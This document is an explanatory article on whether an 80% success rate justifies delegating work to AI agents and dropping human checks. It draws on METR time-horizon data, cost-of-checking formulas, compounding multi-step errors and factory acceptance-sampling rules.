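# The 80% reliability threshold for delegating work to AI agents, and how managers decide when to stop checking

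## What the 80% threshold says and where the figure comes from

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Companies give agents software to write and data to analyse, including jobs that would take a skilled employee half a day. Suppose a manager asks an agent for an analysis of last year's sales, which would take an analyst about four hours, and the agent returns it within the hour. The manager can spend time reading it closely before passing it on, or pass it on unread and risk passing on mistakes. An informal rule puts the threshold for passing work on unread at a success rate of about 80%. The reasoning is that an agent that gets four in five jobs right is roughly as dependable as a competent employee, and managers do not reread everything such an employee hands in.

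An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts at a given kind of task whose results meet a stated standard. Checking means that a person examines a result before anyone uses it. A success rate is meaningful only for a specified kind of task, and in particular a specified length. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the models of that time almost always succeeded on tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. The same models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of some length in between.

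METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's X% time horizon as the length of tasks it completes about X% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then gave each AI agent the same tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which that predicted chance is 50% and 80%.

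A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works alone, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR's timings come mostly from outsiders who knew little about the project beforehand, so the four hours are not those of the manager's own analyst. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repair jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A job that takes four hours for someone who knows the company may therefore count as a much longer one on METR's scale.

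### Three claims that share the number

Someone who says that 80% is good enough may have any of these in mind:

1. The agent succeeds on 80% of tasks of a certain kind and length.
2. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is worth giving the task to.
3. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time no longer needs checking.

Only the claim about the agent's successes is a measurement. The claim about giving it the task concerns a delegation threshold, the success rate above which handing a task to an agent and checking the result takes less work than doing the task oneself. The claim about checking concerns a no-check threshold, the success rate above which checking results takes more effort than the errors it would catch justify. The two thresholds can be very different. If the sales analysis takes four hours to produce and half an hour to check, an agent that fails half the time still saves labour,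 so delegation can be worthwhile well below 80%. Whether anyone should stop checking at 80% depends on the harm an unchecked faulty analysis would do, which could range from a moment's embarrassment to a warehouse full of the wrong stock.

Even the measured 80% could mean either that every task of a given length has a four-in-five chance of success, or that the agent always succeeds at four tasks in five and always fails at the fifth. METR places the truth somewhere between. It gives the example of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, this agent succeeded at every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, went further in an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *The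 AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, saying that on almost all tasks, models succeed every time or fail every time. This matters if the manager needs the sales analysis every month, because the agent's success rate on it may be close to 100% or close to zero, and the manager can't tell which from an average over all jobs of similar length.

### How METR came to report 80%

METR's main measure is the 50% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To check whether that trend depended on the choice of 50%, they computed the horizons again at 80%. The doubling time was 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%, a difference within the margin of error. METR gave this check, which is unrelated to trust, as its reason for the 80% figure.

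The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. At that ratio, OpenAI's o3, which had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, would have an 80% horizon of roughly 18 to 28 minutes. Kwa and colleagues inferred that models which sometimes succeed on difficult tasks "cannot reliably perform tasks of moderate length". This seems to be the closest they come to treating 80% as a standard of reliability.

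In a later note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" (METR, 2026). According to the note, the 80% horizon is also not a fully independent estimate. The fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters, so a change in an agent's results on very hard tasks shifts the whole curve, and better results on those tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

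A 95% or 99% horizon would be more useful to a manager deciding when to stop checking, but METR publishes neither. A METR author estimates in a note that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. The original suite had 170 tasks in all. It is hard to say how much shorter a 99% horizon would be, but Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, argues that requiring high reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than ten-fold. METR stops at 80% partly because its tests cannot support a much higher level, so the fact that nobody publishes a higher one does not show that 80% is sufficient.

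METR built the measure to track AI progress, not to advise managers. In episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026), co-author David Rein described the aim as a single scale for following that progress over many years. He said the danger that most concerns METR is AI that rapidly accelerates its own development. According to the author's note published by METR, a 50% horizon of so many hours does not mean that people can hand over every task shorter than that, and tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. METR does not appear to have called 80% a level of trust anywhere.

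Still, readers could easily mistake the 80% robustness check for a practical standard. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox raises the objection that many real-world tasks require more than 50% reliability, and responds with the 80% version of METR's chart. Fox's point is only that the exponential trend also holds at 80%, but a hurried reader could conclude that real work requires 80% reliability.

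### Who treats 80% as a threshold

The closest thing to a named threshold of 80% comes from forecasting. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, only much faster and more cheaply. They reasoned that such a system would need somewhat less than 50% reliability on long projects if its skills were as evenly spread as those of the human researchers. The AIs of 2025 were strong at some tasks and weak at others, and might need 90% or more. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 80% for the future system, whose skills they expected to be more even than those of 2025's AIs, and marked the figure as highly uncertain. They chose it because it seemed roughly right and let them use data that METR already reported at that level. The threshold is part of a forecast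 of AI ability, and they do not offer it as the point at which people could stop reading the coder's work.

No study appears to establish 80% as the success rate at which people can stop checking an agent's work, and no organisation seems to recommend it. Sources that do give a threshold for unchecked work set it higher. Oliver Wyman, a management consultancy, puts it at 99% for most business processes in *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, and says that below this level a company must check every output and loses the efficiency it hoped for. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, by researchers who study the reliability of agents, asks for 99.9% to 99.999% where agents act on their own and the stakes are high. These thresholds are also judgements, and they range from one failure in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand. The term "high reliability" has no fixed number either.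 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses 90% as its example in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

Another possible origin is advice about delegating to people. QuoteProject, a collection of quotations, credits the leadership author John C. Maxwell with saying to delegate whatever someone else can do 80% as well, but gives no book or date. Eikenberry (2026), in *Judging the Success of Leadership Development*, suggests that managers look for tasks that someone else could do "80% as well (and that is good enough)". Wake Forest University's *From Super-Doer to Sustainable Leader* instead has a 70% rule, as does the productivity site Asian Efficiency, which extended its rule from human assistants to AI in February 2026.

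These maxims may have influenced how people view AI agents with an 80% success rate, but that is a guess. The 80% in them also means something different. A colleague who does a job 80% as well as the manager hands in a usable, slightly worse report every time, whereas an agent with an 80% success rate may hand in four excellent reports and a fifth that is wrong. The maxims are also about which tasks to delegate, and don't address whether the manager should check the finished work.

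### Arguments for and against relaxing at 80%

People who would relax checking at 80% can point out that employees also make mistakes and that their managers accept this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the related argument that a fixed percentage is a poor yardstick for long tasks, and that agents are better compared with the human success rate at each task length. (METR itself gives its human success rates little weight, because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks.) Failed attempts are also cheap to repeat. Kwa and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, at about $144 an hour. Checking uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. Maintainers of METR's software spent an average of 3.5 minutes grading each solution to its repair jobs, most of which a maintainer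 could do in 5 to 20 minutes. Where mistakes are soon noticed and easy to fix, reading every result may take more time than fixing the mistakes.

But a manager who takes twenty results a week from an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, and reads none of them, passes on four faulty ones on average without knowing which. A success rate also counts a wrong heading in an internal memo and a deleted customer database as one failure each, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* warns that even infrequent failures can be a critical obstacle to deployment if they are severe. Retrying helps only once somebody has noticed the failure, which takes some kind of check, and it does not help with tasks that the agent fails every time. Errors also accumulate when one result feeds into the next, as when a manager bases a budget on a sales analysis that nobody has read. Oliver Wyman calculates that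 a five-step process with an 80% chance of success at each step comes out right only 33% of the time. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that even an agent with 95% accuracy per step "becomes chaotic" over twenty steps; if the steps fail independently, all twenty succeed about 36% of the time.

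## When checking costs more than it saves

A manager who knows that an agent succeeds 80% of the time still needs to know how long a check takes and how much harm a missed error would do before deciding how much to check. The manager needs one short formula for deciding when to delegate and another for deciding when to stop checking.

### Whether to hand the task over

Let H be the time a person needs to do the task unaided, t the time that person spends instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking its result, and p the agent's success rate on tasks of that kind. Suppose the person checks every result, spots every faulty one and redoes it from scratch. Delegating then costs t every time, and a further H in the share of cases, 1 − p, where the agent fails. It saves time on average when

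t + (1 − p)H < H

Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives t < pH, so the delegation threshold is

p > t/H

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, calls this trade-off the "Equation of Agentic Work" in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*. In one example, a task takes a person an hour and an AI a few minutes, but checking the answer takes half an hour. Ignoring the AI's few minutes, t/H is 30/60, so delegation saves time on average if the AI succeeds more than 50% of the time. Mollick sets a stricter standard and would delegate such a task only if success were very likely. At 80% the average saving is 18 minutes, and a badly worded instruction could easily cancel that saving.

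Mollick's other example is a ten-hour task. If instructing the agent and checking its work still take half an hour, the threshold is 30/600, or 5%, so an agent that succeeds one time in twenty breaks even. Mollick thinks several hours of work with the AI could be worthwhile on a task this long. If instructing and checking take three hours, the threshold is 30%, still far below 80%.

*GDPval*, a paper by OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), applies the same formula to measured times. Experts compared AI models' work with that of professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. The tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's version took 109, so the threshold for saving time is about 27%. A model succeeded if the expert preferred its version. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so a professional who tried it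 first and redid its failures would have worked at 0.87 times the unaided speed. With o4-mini, which succeeded 29.1% of the time, the professional would have roughly broken even, and with GPT-5, at 39%, would have worked 1.12 times as fast as unaided.

Mollick later used a 72% success rate for GPT-5.2, counting ties with the experts as successes, and estimated a saving of three hours on a seven-hour task. The formula gives four hours with the one hour of evaluation that Mollick assumes, but three with GDPval's measured times. The time spent checking therefore makes a large difference even at a high success rate.

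Having the agent retry failed tasks, instead of redoing them by hand, does not change the threshold. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, a good result takes 1/p attempts on average. At time t per attempt, the average total is t/p, which is less than H exactly when p is greater than t/H. But retrying increases both the loss below the threshold and the gain above it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that with repeated attempts, a professional would work at 0.46 times the unaided speed using GPT-4o and 1.39 times using GPT-5. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because agents fail some tasks every time.

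The formula also treats a faulty result as worthless, though it often has some value. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) varied the time needed to fix a failed GDPval draft from zero to that of a complete redo, and found that the speed-up from GPT-5 ranged from 1.12 to 3.56 times. If fixing a faulty draft takes half as long as starting again, delegating Mollick's one-hour task breaks even at a success rate of zero.

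But the formula assumes that the person catches every error. Suppose that the check on the ten-hour task catches only half the faulty results, and that each one it misses loses 25 hours. A failure then loses 17.5 hours on average, because half of failures mean ten hours of redoing the task and the other half mean 25 hours of damage. Delegating saves 9.5 hours when the agent succeeds, so it saves time overall only if the agent fails less than 9.5/17.5, or 54%, of the time. This raises the delegation threshold from 5% to 46%.

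Even with a perfect agent, someone who checks everything still spends t on each task. That limits the speed-up to H/t, which is twofold for Mollick's one-hour task and, by Lijo's calculation, about 3.6-fold for GPT-5 on GDPval. As the agent improves, a larger share of the remaining human time goes into reading correct work.

### Whether to check the result

Suppose the agent has finished. Let c be the cost of a check and d the detection rate, the share of faulty results that the check catches. Let L be the loss that catching an error avoids, meaning the damage the error would have done minus the cost of putting it right now. The result is faulty with probability 1 − p, the check catches the fault with probability d, and each catch saves L. A check therefore saves (1 − p)dL on average, and it is not worth making when

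(1 − p)dL < c

Dividing by dL and rearranging gives the no-check threshold:

p > 1 − c/(dL)

Whether checking is worthwhile doesn't depend directly on H, the time the task would take a person. A long task matters only because it may take longer to check or do more damage if it goes wrong.

For the sales analysis, c is 30 minutes. Assume for now that a careful reading catches every error, so d is 1. If catching an error saves 150 minutes, the threshold is 1 − 30/150, or 80%. A manager who receives twenty such analyses a week from an agent with an 80% success rate would spend ten hours reading them and save ten hours by catching four errors, at 2.5 hours each. But if catching an error saves 25 hours, because someone would otherwise have ordered the wrong stock, the same ten hours of reading save 100 hours, and the threshold is 98%. So 80% is the right threshold only when catching an error saves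 five times as much time as a check takes.

| Saved by each caught error | No-check threshold if a 30-minute check catches every error | If it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 0% |
| 2.5 hours | 80% | 60% |
| 5 hours | 90% | 80% |
| 25 hours | 98% | 96% |
| 100 hours | 99.5% | 99% |

Few managers could put a figure on L, but they can more easily judge whether it exceeds the break-even loss, which is 150 minutes at a success rate of 80% and half an hour per check. Lijo recommends reporting AI time savings in this way. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if the loss per error is less than 600 minutes. The success rate is also uncertain, since the manager can only estimate it from a record of checked work.

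L is an average over all the errors an agent makes, so a few very bad ones can dominate it. Suppose nineteen errors in twenty lose an hour each and the twentieth loses 200 hours. The average loss is then about eleven hours, which puts the threshold above 95%. A manager who went by the typical one-hour error would stop checking at 50%. A manager who has seen only a dozen mistakes may well not have seen a 200-hour error yet. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

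Factories had this rule long before AI agents. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), the statistician W. Edwards Deming compared the share of defective parts in a delivery with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). If the share is below that ratio, inspection costs more than it saves. If it is above, the factory should inspect every part. This is the same threshold with d set to 1.

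SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the assumptions behind Deming's rule, including that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves and that a defective part always makes the product fail that test. So a factory that stops inspecting parts still finds the bad ones, but later and at greater expense. A sales analysis may never get a second check, so a manager who stops reading may not learn that the error rate has risen.

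Deming's rule is to check everything or nothing, but a person can also skim. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error shrinks steadily with the time spent looking. In the worked example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses ten hours. The best check then lasts about 16 minutes if the agent fails 20% of the time and about four minutes if it fails 2% of the time. If the agent fails less than 0.85% of the time, the best choice is not to check.

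In this model, someone who always checks for the best length of time lets through errors at a constant rate of 0.85% until the agent's own failure rate drops below that. Until then, a better agent makes the work faster but not more accurate.

In the model, misjudging the agent also wastes time. If the manager believes the agent fails 2% of the time when it really fails 20% of the time, each task seems to take about 12 minutes less, but the extra errors turn this into a net loss of more than half an hour. Thinking the agent is ten times worse than it is wastes about seven minutes.

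Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. Lijo told the reviewer that a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error would waste ten hours, so checking every line saved time only if more than 4.5% of the briefs were faulty. The reviewer switched to full checks at about that rate. When told that 2% of briefs were faulty, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more it checked every line in every review.

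Lijo then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Based on the times given in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes per brief and lost 135. The result shows how much harm a wrong estimate of p can do when a reviewer follows the formula. It isn't evidence about people, who seldom have these times written out for them.

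### When the check is a poor one

Checks rarely catch every error, and experiments on imperfect automation measure how many people miss. Suppose reading the sales analysis catches only half the errors, and each caught error still saves 150 minutes. The no-check threshold becomes 1 − 30/(0.5 × 150), or 60%.

The threshold has fallen because each caught error now takes twice as much reading. The agent's work is no safer than before, so the lower threshold is not a reason to trust a worse agent. At a success rate of 60%, eight of the week's twenty analyses are faulty. Reading all twenty takes ten hours and catches four of the faulty ones, and the four that are missed take up another ten hours. Reading none of them means losing twenty hours to errors. The total is twenty hours either way, twice what it would be with a check that catches everything. If the check caught only one error in five,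 the threshold would fall to zero, and reading would save no time overall even with an agent that failed every time.

The no-check formula compares reading a result with using it unread, and leaves out the option of not giving the agent the task. If no useful check exists, the manager has to compare the expected damage with the work saved. Write D for the full damage done by a faulty result and ignore the few minutes of instruction. Unchecked delegation then beats doing the task by hand when (1 − p)D < H, or

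p > 1 − H/D

If an analysis takes four hours and a failed one does 25 hours of damage, delegating it breaks even when the agent succeeds 84% of the time. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would save four hours of work but do five hours of damage on average. Leaving the analysis to the analyst would take less time overall, assuming the analyst makes no comparable mistakes.

This comparison is consistent with the 98% reliability threshold that METR's January 2026 note sets for critical tasks with hard-to-verify results, though the note includes no calculation. In the formula, a 98% threshold means that a faulty result does fifty times as much damage as the task saves in labour, or 200 hours for the four-hour analysis. Damage on that scale is plausible for a change to a payment system but unlikely for an internal summary.

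METR's author also expects agents that take on longer tasks to fail in more complicated ways, so that a person has to do more work each time they correct or redirect the agent. If so, c rises and d may fall while p improves. A manager who kept the same half-hour check would then catch a smaller share of the errors.

### When the person checking does not bear the loss

In all these calculations, the same person checks the work and bears the loss from an error. In a company, an employee does the checking, but the employer bears most of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation mathematically. A worker chooses how often to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking, and redoes the task by hand after finding an error. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The worker weighs a personal stake in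 success against the effort. The employer has a larger stake but sees only the outcome.

In the model, the net value of checking has the same form as (1 − p)dL − c. L is the worker's own stake in a correct result times the chance of redoing the work correctly, minus the effort of redoing it. An employee with little to lose from an error therefore has a small L and a low no-check threshold, even if the error would badly harm the company.

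The best choice for the worker is always to do everything by hand, to delegate everything unchecked, or to delegate everything and check it. The gain from delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. A slight change in the AI's ability or the worker's skill at checking can therefore make the worker switch from one option to another. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with the amount delegated, partial delegation could be the best choice, and the switch became more gradual.

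Their main illustration shows how a sensible worker can harm the employer. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. Suppose the worker is bad at checking and the task takes 2 units of effort. Delegating without a check loses the worker 1.4 units through the lower success rate but saves 2 units of effort, so the worker delegates. The employer loses 2.6 units and gains 0.6 from the saved effort, since it bears only three-tenths of that effort.

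Suppose the AI had succeeded only 55% of the time. Delegating would have lost the worker 2.8 units to save 2, so the worker would have done the task by hand and succeeded 75% of the time. At 65%, the worker delegates, so the AI's improvement lowers the success rate of the finished work from 75% to 65%. This happens even though the worker is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI. In the model, the problem grows when workers overestimate the AI and shrinks when employers pay them for checking that the employer can observe.

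Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. A reading counted as correct only if all fourteen findings matched the experts'. The clinician alone was correct on 17 of 38 cases, the AI alone on 14, and the clinician with the AI's output on 15. Working with the AI took about a third less time. Huang and colleagues inferred from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Under the model, working without the AI was the better choice. The 9% depends on a single case, the difference between 14 and 15, and they present this as a demonstration of how to fit the model rather than a test of it.

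### Errors over several steps

When one step uses the output of another, errors accumulate. In Oliver Wyman's example, a process with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time gets all five right only 33% of the time. If a process has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. For the five-step process to reach 80%, each step has to succeed about 95.6% of the time, and for 98%, about 99.6%.

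Even when each step is very reliable, the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports a measured success rate of 97.08% for calls between systems in a clinical workflow. At that rate, five calls would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%.

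These figures assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. If they don't, the per-step rates are a poor guide to how often the whole job succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a two-step example based on a coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplication gives one quarter. But if both steps succeed on heads, the true figure is one half, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. Five steps at 80% could all succeed as often as 80% of the time if they always fail on the same jobs, or never if each fails on a different fifth of the jobs.

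In practice, failures often cluster. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs in simulated online services, singly and in chains of up to 20. Excluding groups of chains in which no model ever succeeded, the models completed 74% of the 20-job chains, while multiplying their success rates on single jobs predicted 41%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which covered only the last job and the earlier jobs it depended on. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that can handle a service's early jobs can usually handle the later ones. If so, pⁿ underestimates how often the model will complete a chain.

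A success rate measured on short jobs may overstate how reliable the same agent is on long ones, because a step may become harder inside a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two openly available models the same problems at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the shared ones. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of data in the longer versions.

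METR's results by task length cannot show which effect is stronger. If an agent ran the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was only a quarter to a sixth. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandons an earlier hypothesis that the risk is constant and concludes that it falls as the agent proceeds. But Zhao proves that the same results can arise when the risk is constant within every task and some tasks are riskier than others. The results are even compatible with a risk that rises during the task. A manager therefore can't infer from them that an agent is safe to leave alone once it has got through the first hour.

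Agents that noticed and repaired their own mistakes would also push success above pⁿ, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that across 2,518 recorded runs, agents seldom caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. So it helps for a person to check partway through. Suppose an analysis has five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, and each step takes six minutes to read, or 30 minutes in total. A manager who reads only the finished analysis, and has the agent start again whenever it is wrong, needs about three attempts and 92 minutes of reading on average. Reading each step as it arrives, and having the agent redo only the faulty ones, takes about 38 minutes on average.

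## How many checked results justify checking fewer

The no-check formula requires the agent's success rate, which a manager can only estimate from checked results. If 16 of 20 analyses are correct, the estimate is 80%, but with so few results, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 93%. A manager who assumes 80% would get twice as many faulty analyses as expected if the true rate were 60%, and about a third as many if it were 93%.

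A manager who has settled on 80% as the threshold therefore needs a record better than 80%, and the simplest is an unbroken run of successes. Suppose the agent's true rate is exactly 80% and its results succeed or fail independently. The chance of n correct results in a row is then 0.8ⁿ, which is 5.5% for thirteen results and 4.4% for fourteen. An agent at 80% or below would produce fourteen in a row less than one time in twenty, so fourteen in a row show with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 80%. For any threshold p, the run has to be long enough that

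pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

With p = 0.8 this gives 2.996/0.223, or 13.4, which rounds up to 14.

If one result was faulty, the calculation adds the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none. For an agent that is 80% reliable, the sum over n results is 0.8ⁿ + n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 5% at 22 results. The same method gives the number of results needed for other thresholds.

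| Success rate to exceed | Checked results needed if none is faulty | If one is faulty | Reading time if none is faulty, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 2.5 hours |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 7 hours |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 14.5 hours |
| 98% | 149 | 236 | 74.5 hours |
| 99.5% | 598 | 947 | 299 hours |

A manager who receives twenty results a week can gather enough evidence of 80% reliability within a week. Checking every result, the manager would need nearly two months to establish 98% reliability and about seven months to establish 99.5%.

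Good agents often fail these tests. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 23% chance of getting fourteen in a row, so a broken run is weak evidence that the agent is below 80%. The manager also has to decide in advance which fourteen results will count, because anyone who waits for a run of fourteen will eventually see one. With an agent at exactly 80%, that takes 109 results on average, or between five and six weeks.

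95% confidence does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. Suppose a company tries out many agents, and nine in ten succeed 80% of the time while the rest succeed 98% of the time. About a third of the agents that get fourteen tasks in a row right will still be 80% agents, because most of the agents tried were.

Errors that the reader misses also make the agent's record look better than it is. If a check catches only half the faulty results, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 90% of the time. The manager then needs 29 apparently correct results in a row, instead of 14, to show that the true rate exceeds 80%.

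### Sampling rules from factories

Once the record is good enough, the manager could read a random sample of the work instead of all of it. Factories have long checked deliveries of parts this way, a method called acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the number of defective parts in the sample is no higher than a set limit. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) has tables of sample sizes and limits. Inspection starts at the normal level, and the document gives rules for inspecting more or less as the record changes.

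| Change of level | When inspectors make it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | They reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | They accept ten lots in a row, the samples contain few enough defects, production is steady and less inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | They reject a single lot, or production becomes irregular |
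| Tightened to none | They have rejected five lots under tightened inspection |

At the last of these changes, inspectors stop accepting lots based on samples until the supplier has corrected the problem, then resume at the tightened level. They relax inspection only after ten good lots but restore it after one bad lot.

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard, has the same basic structure. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts its rules, which require a running score of at least 30 instead of the ten accepted lots. The 2026 edition also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots once a supplier and product have qualified.

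The previous edition of these rules, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), covers "data or records" and administrative procedures as well as manufactured parts. But part of its stated purpose is to put economic and psychological pressure on the supplier to keep quality up. An AI agent won't take more care next week because a manager rejected its work this week, so only the protection for the buyer carries over to AI agents.

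The manager can apply the rules to the sales analyses by treating each week's twenty as a lot. Suppose normal checking means reading five at random, tightened checking ten, and reduced checking two. (These sample sizes are illustrative and don't come from the standards' tables.) If the sample contains a faulty analysis, the manager rejects the week's lot and reads the rest of it.

Under this scheme, an agent with an 80% success rate has a 96% chance of at least two rejected weeks in the first five, which triggers tightened checking. Sampling then stops after another five or six weeks on average. To reach reduced checking, the agent would need ten accepted weeks in a row, which means fifty consecutive correct results. The chance of that in any given ten weeks is about one in 70,000 for this agent and 36% for an agent with a 98% success rate.

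A manager whose errors do little harm could accept a week with one or two faulty analyses in the sample. The military standard doesn't cover 80% reliability, though. The Department of Defense allows a target of at most 10% defective units, and it adds that even a permitted target gives the supplier no right to deliver a defective unit.

Work that arrives in a steady stream doesn't have to be grouped into lots for checking. *MIL-STD-1916*, another American military standard, includes rules based on the number of units inspected, under which two defects close together trigger tightened inspection. Inspection returns to normal only after a long enough run without a defect, and only if somebody has corrected the cause. For an agent, correcting the cause might mean discovering that it was reading refunds as sales and changing its instructions.

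### What a 10% sample lets through

In the example, reduced checking means reading a tenth of the work. If the manager picks that tenth at random, each faulty result has a one-in-ten chance of being read. The chance that exactly k faulty results get through before the manager catches one is 0.9ᵏ × 0.1, so on average nine (0.9/0.1) get through. About one time in twenty, 28 or more do. If the manager catches only half of the errors in the results they read, the average rises to 19.

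How long this takes depends on the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time produces ten faulty results in two and a half weeks, so the manager soon finds out. At 98%, ten faulty results take about six months. If each faulty analysis does 25 hours of damage, nine of them do 225 hours in either case.

A 10% sample also builds up a record slowly. It yields two checked analyses a week, so checking fourteen takes seven weeks and checking 149 takes almost a year and a half. Reading every analysis at first and sampling later provides the evidence much sooner.

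### Why one average misleads

Suppose that sixteen of the week's twenty results are routine summaries, which the agent gets right 95% of the time, and four are forecasts, which it gets right 20% of the time. The overall success rate is 80%. In an average week, four results are faulty, and 3.2 of those are forecasts. If a caught error saves 2.5 hours, reading the forecasts takes two hours a week and saves eight. The summaries take eight hours to read, and catching their errors saves only two. The 80% average is exactly at the no-check threshold, so a manager who looked only at that figure would have no reason to check one kind of work rather than the other. If forecasts grew to half of the work, the average would fall to 57.5% without any change in the agent.

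Failures also cluster within one type of task. The fourteen-in-a-row calculation assumes that the results are independent, but results that share a data source or a set of instructions tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the fourteen analyses cover two clients, and the agent either understands a client's accounts or gets every analysis of them wrong. The manager then has only two independent observations. An agent that understands four clients in five would get all fourteen analyses right 64% of the time. Repeating one task many times has the same weakness, since an agent may always succeed or always fail at that task.

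The remedy is to keep a separate record for each type of task and use that record to decide how much of that work to check. The factory standards follow the same principle. ISO applies its scheme separately to each producer and each production process, and the Department of Defense wants each lot to consist, as far as practicable, of units of one type made under essentially the same conditions.

Managers should also keep separate records for errors that do different amounts of damage. The Department of Defense classes a defect as critical if it could endanger people or disable a major system, as major if it is likely to cause the product to fail or make it much less usable, and as minor if it hardly affects use. Inspectors apply the switching rules to each class independently, so a long record without critical defects doesn't make up for a run of major ones. In the sales analyses, a clumsy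 chart title would be a minor error and a wrong total a major one. If the agent had access to the customer database, deleting it would be a critical error.

Sampling does little to prevent rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one result in a thousand contains a critical error, a manager would need to check 2,995 results and find no such error. It is more practical to have a person approve every action that could cause a disaster, or to deny the agent the access it would need to take those actions.

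Splitting the record requires more checking, because each part needs its own fourteen results, or 149. An agent that writes a report once a month would take more than a year to produce fourteen. Managers can pool tasks that use the same data and skills, but pooling may hide a difference between them.

### When the model or its instructions change

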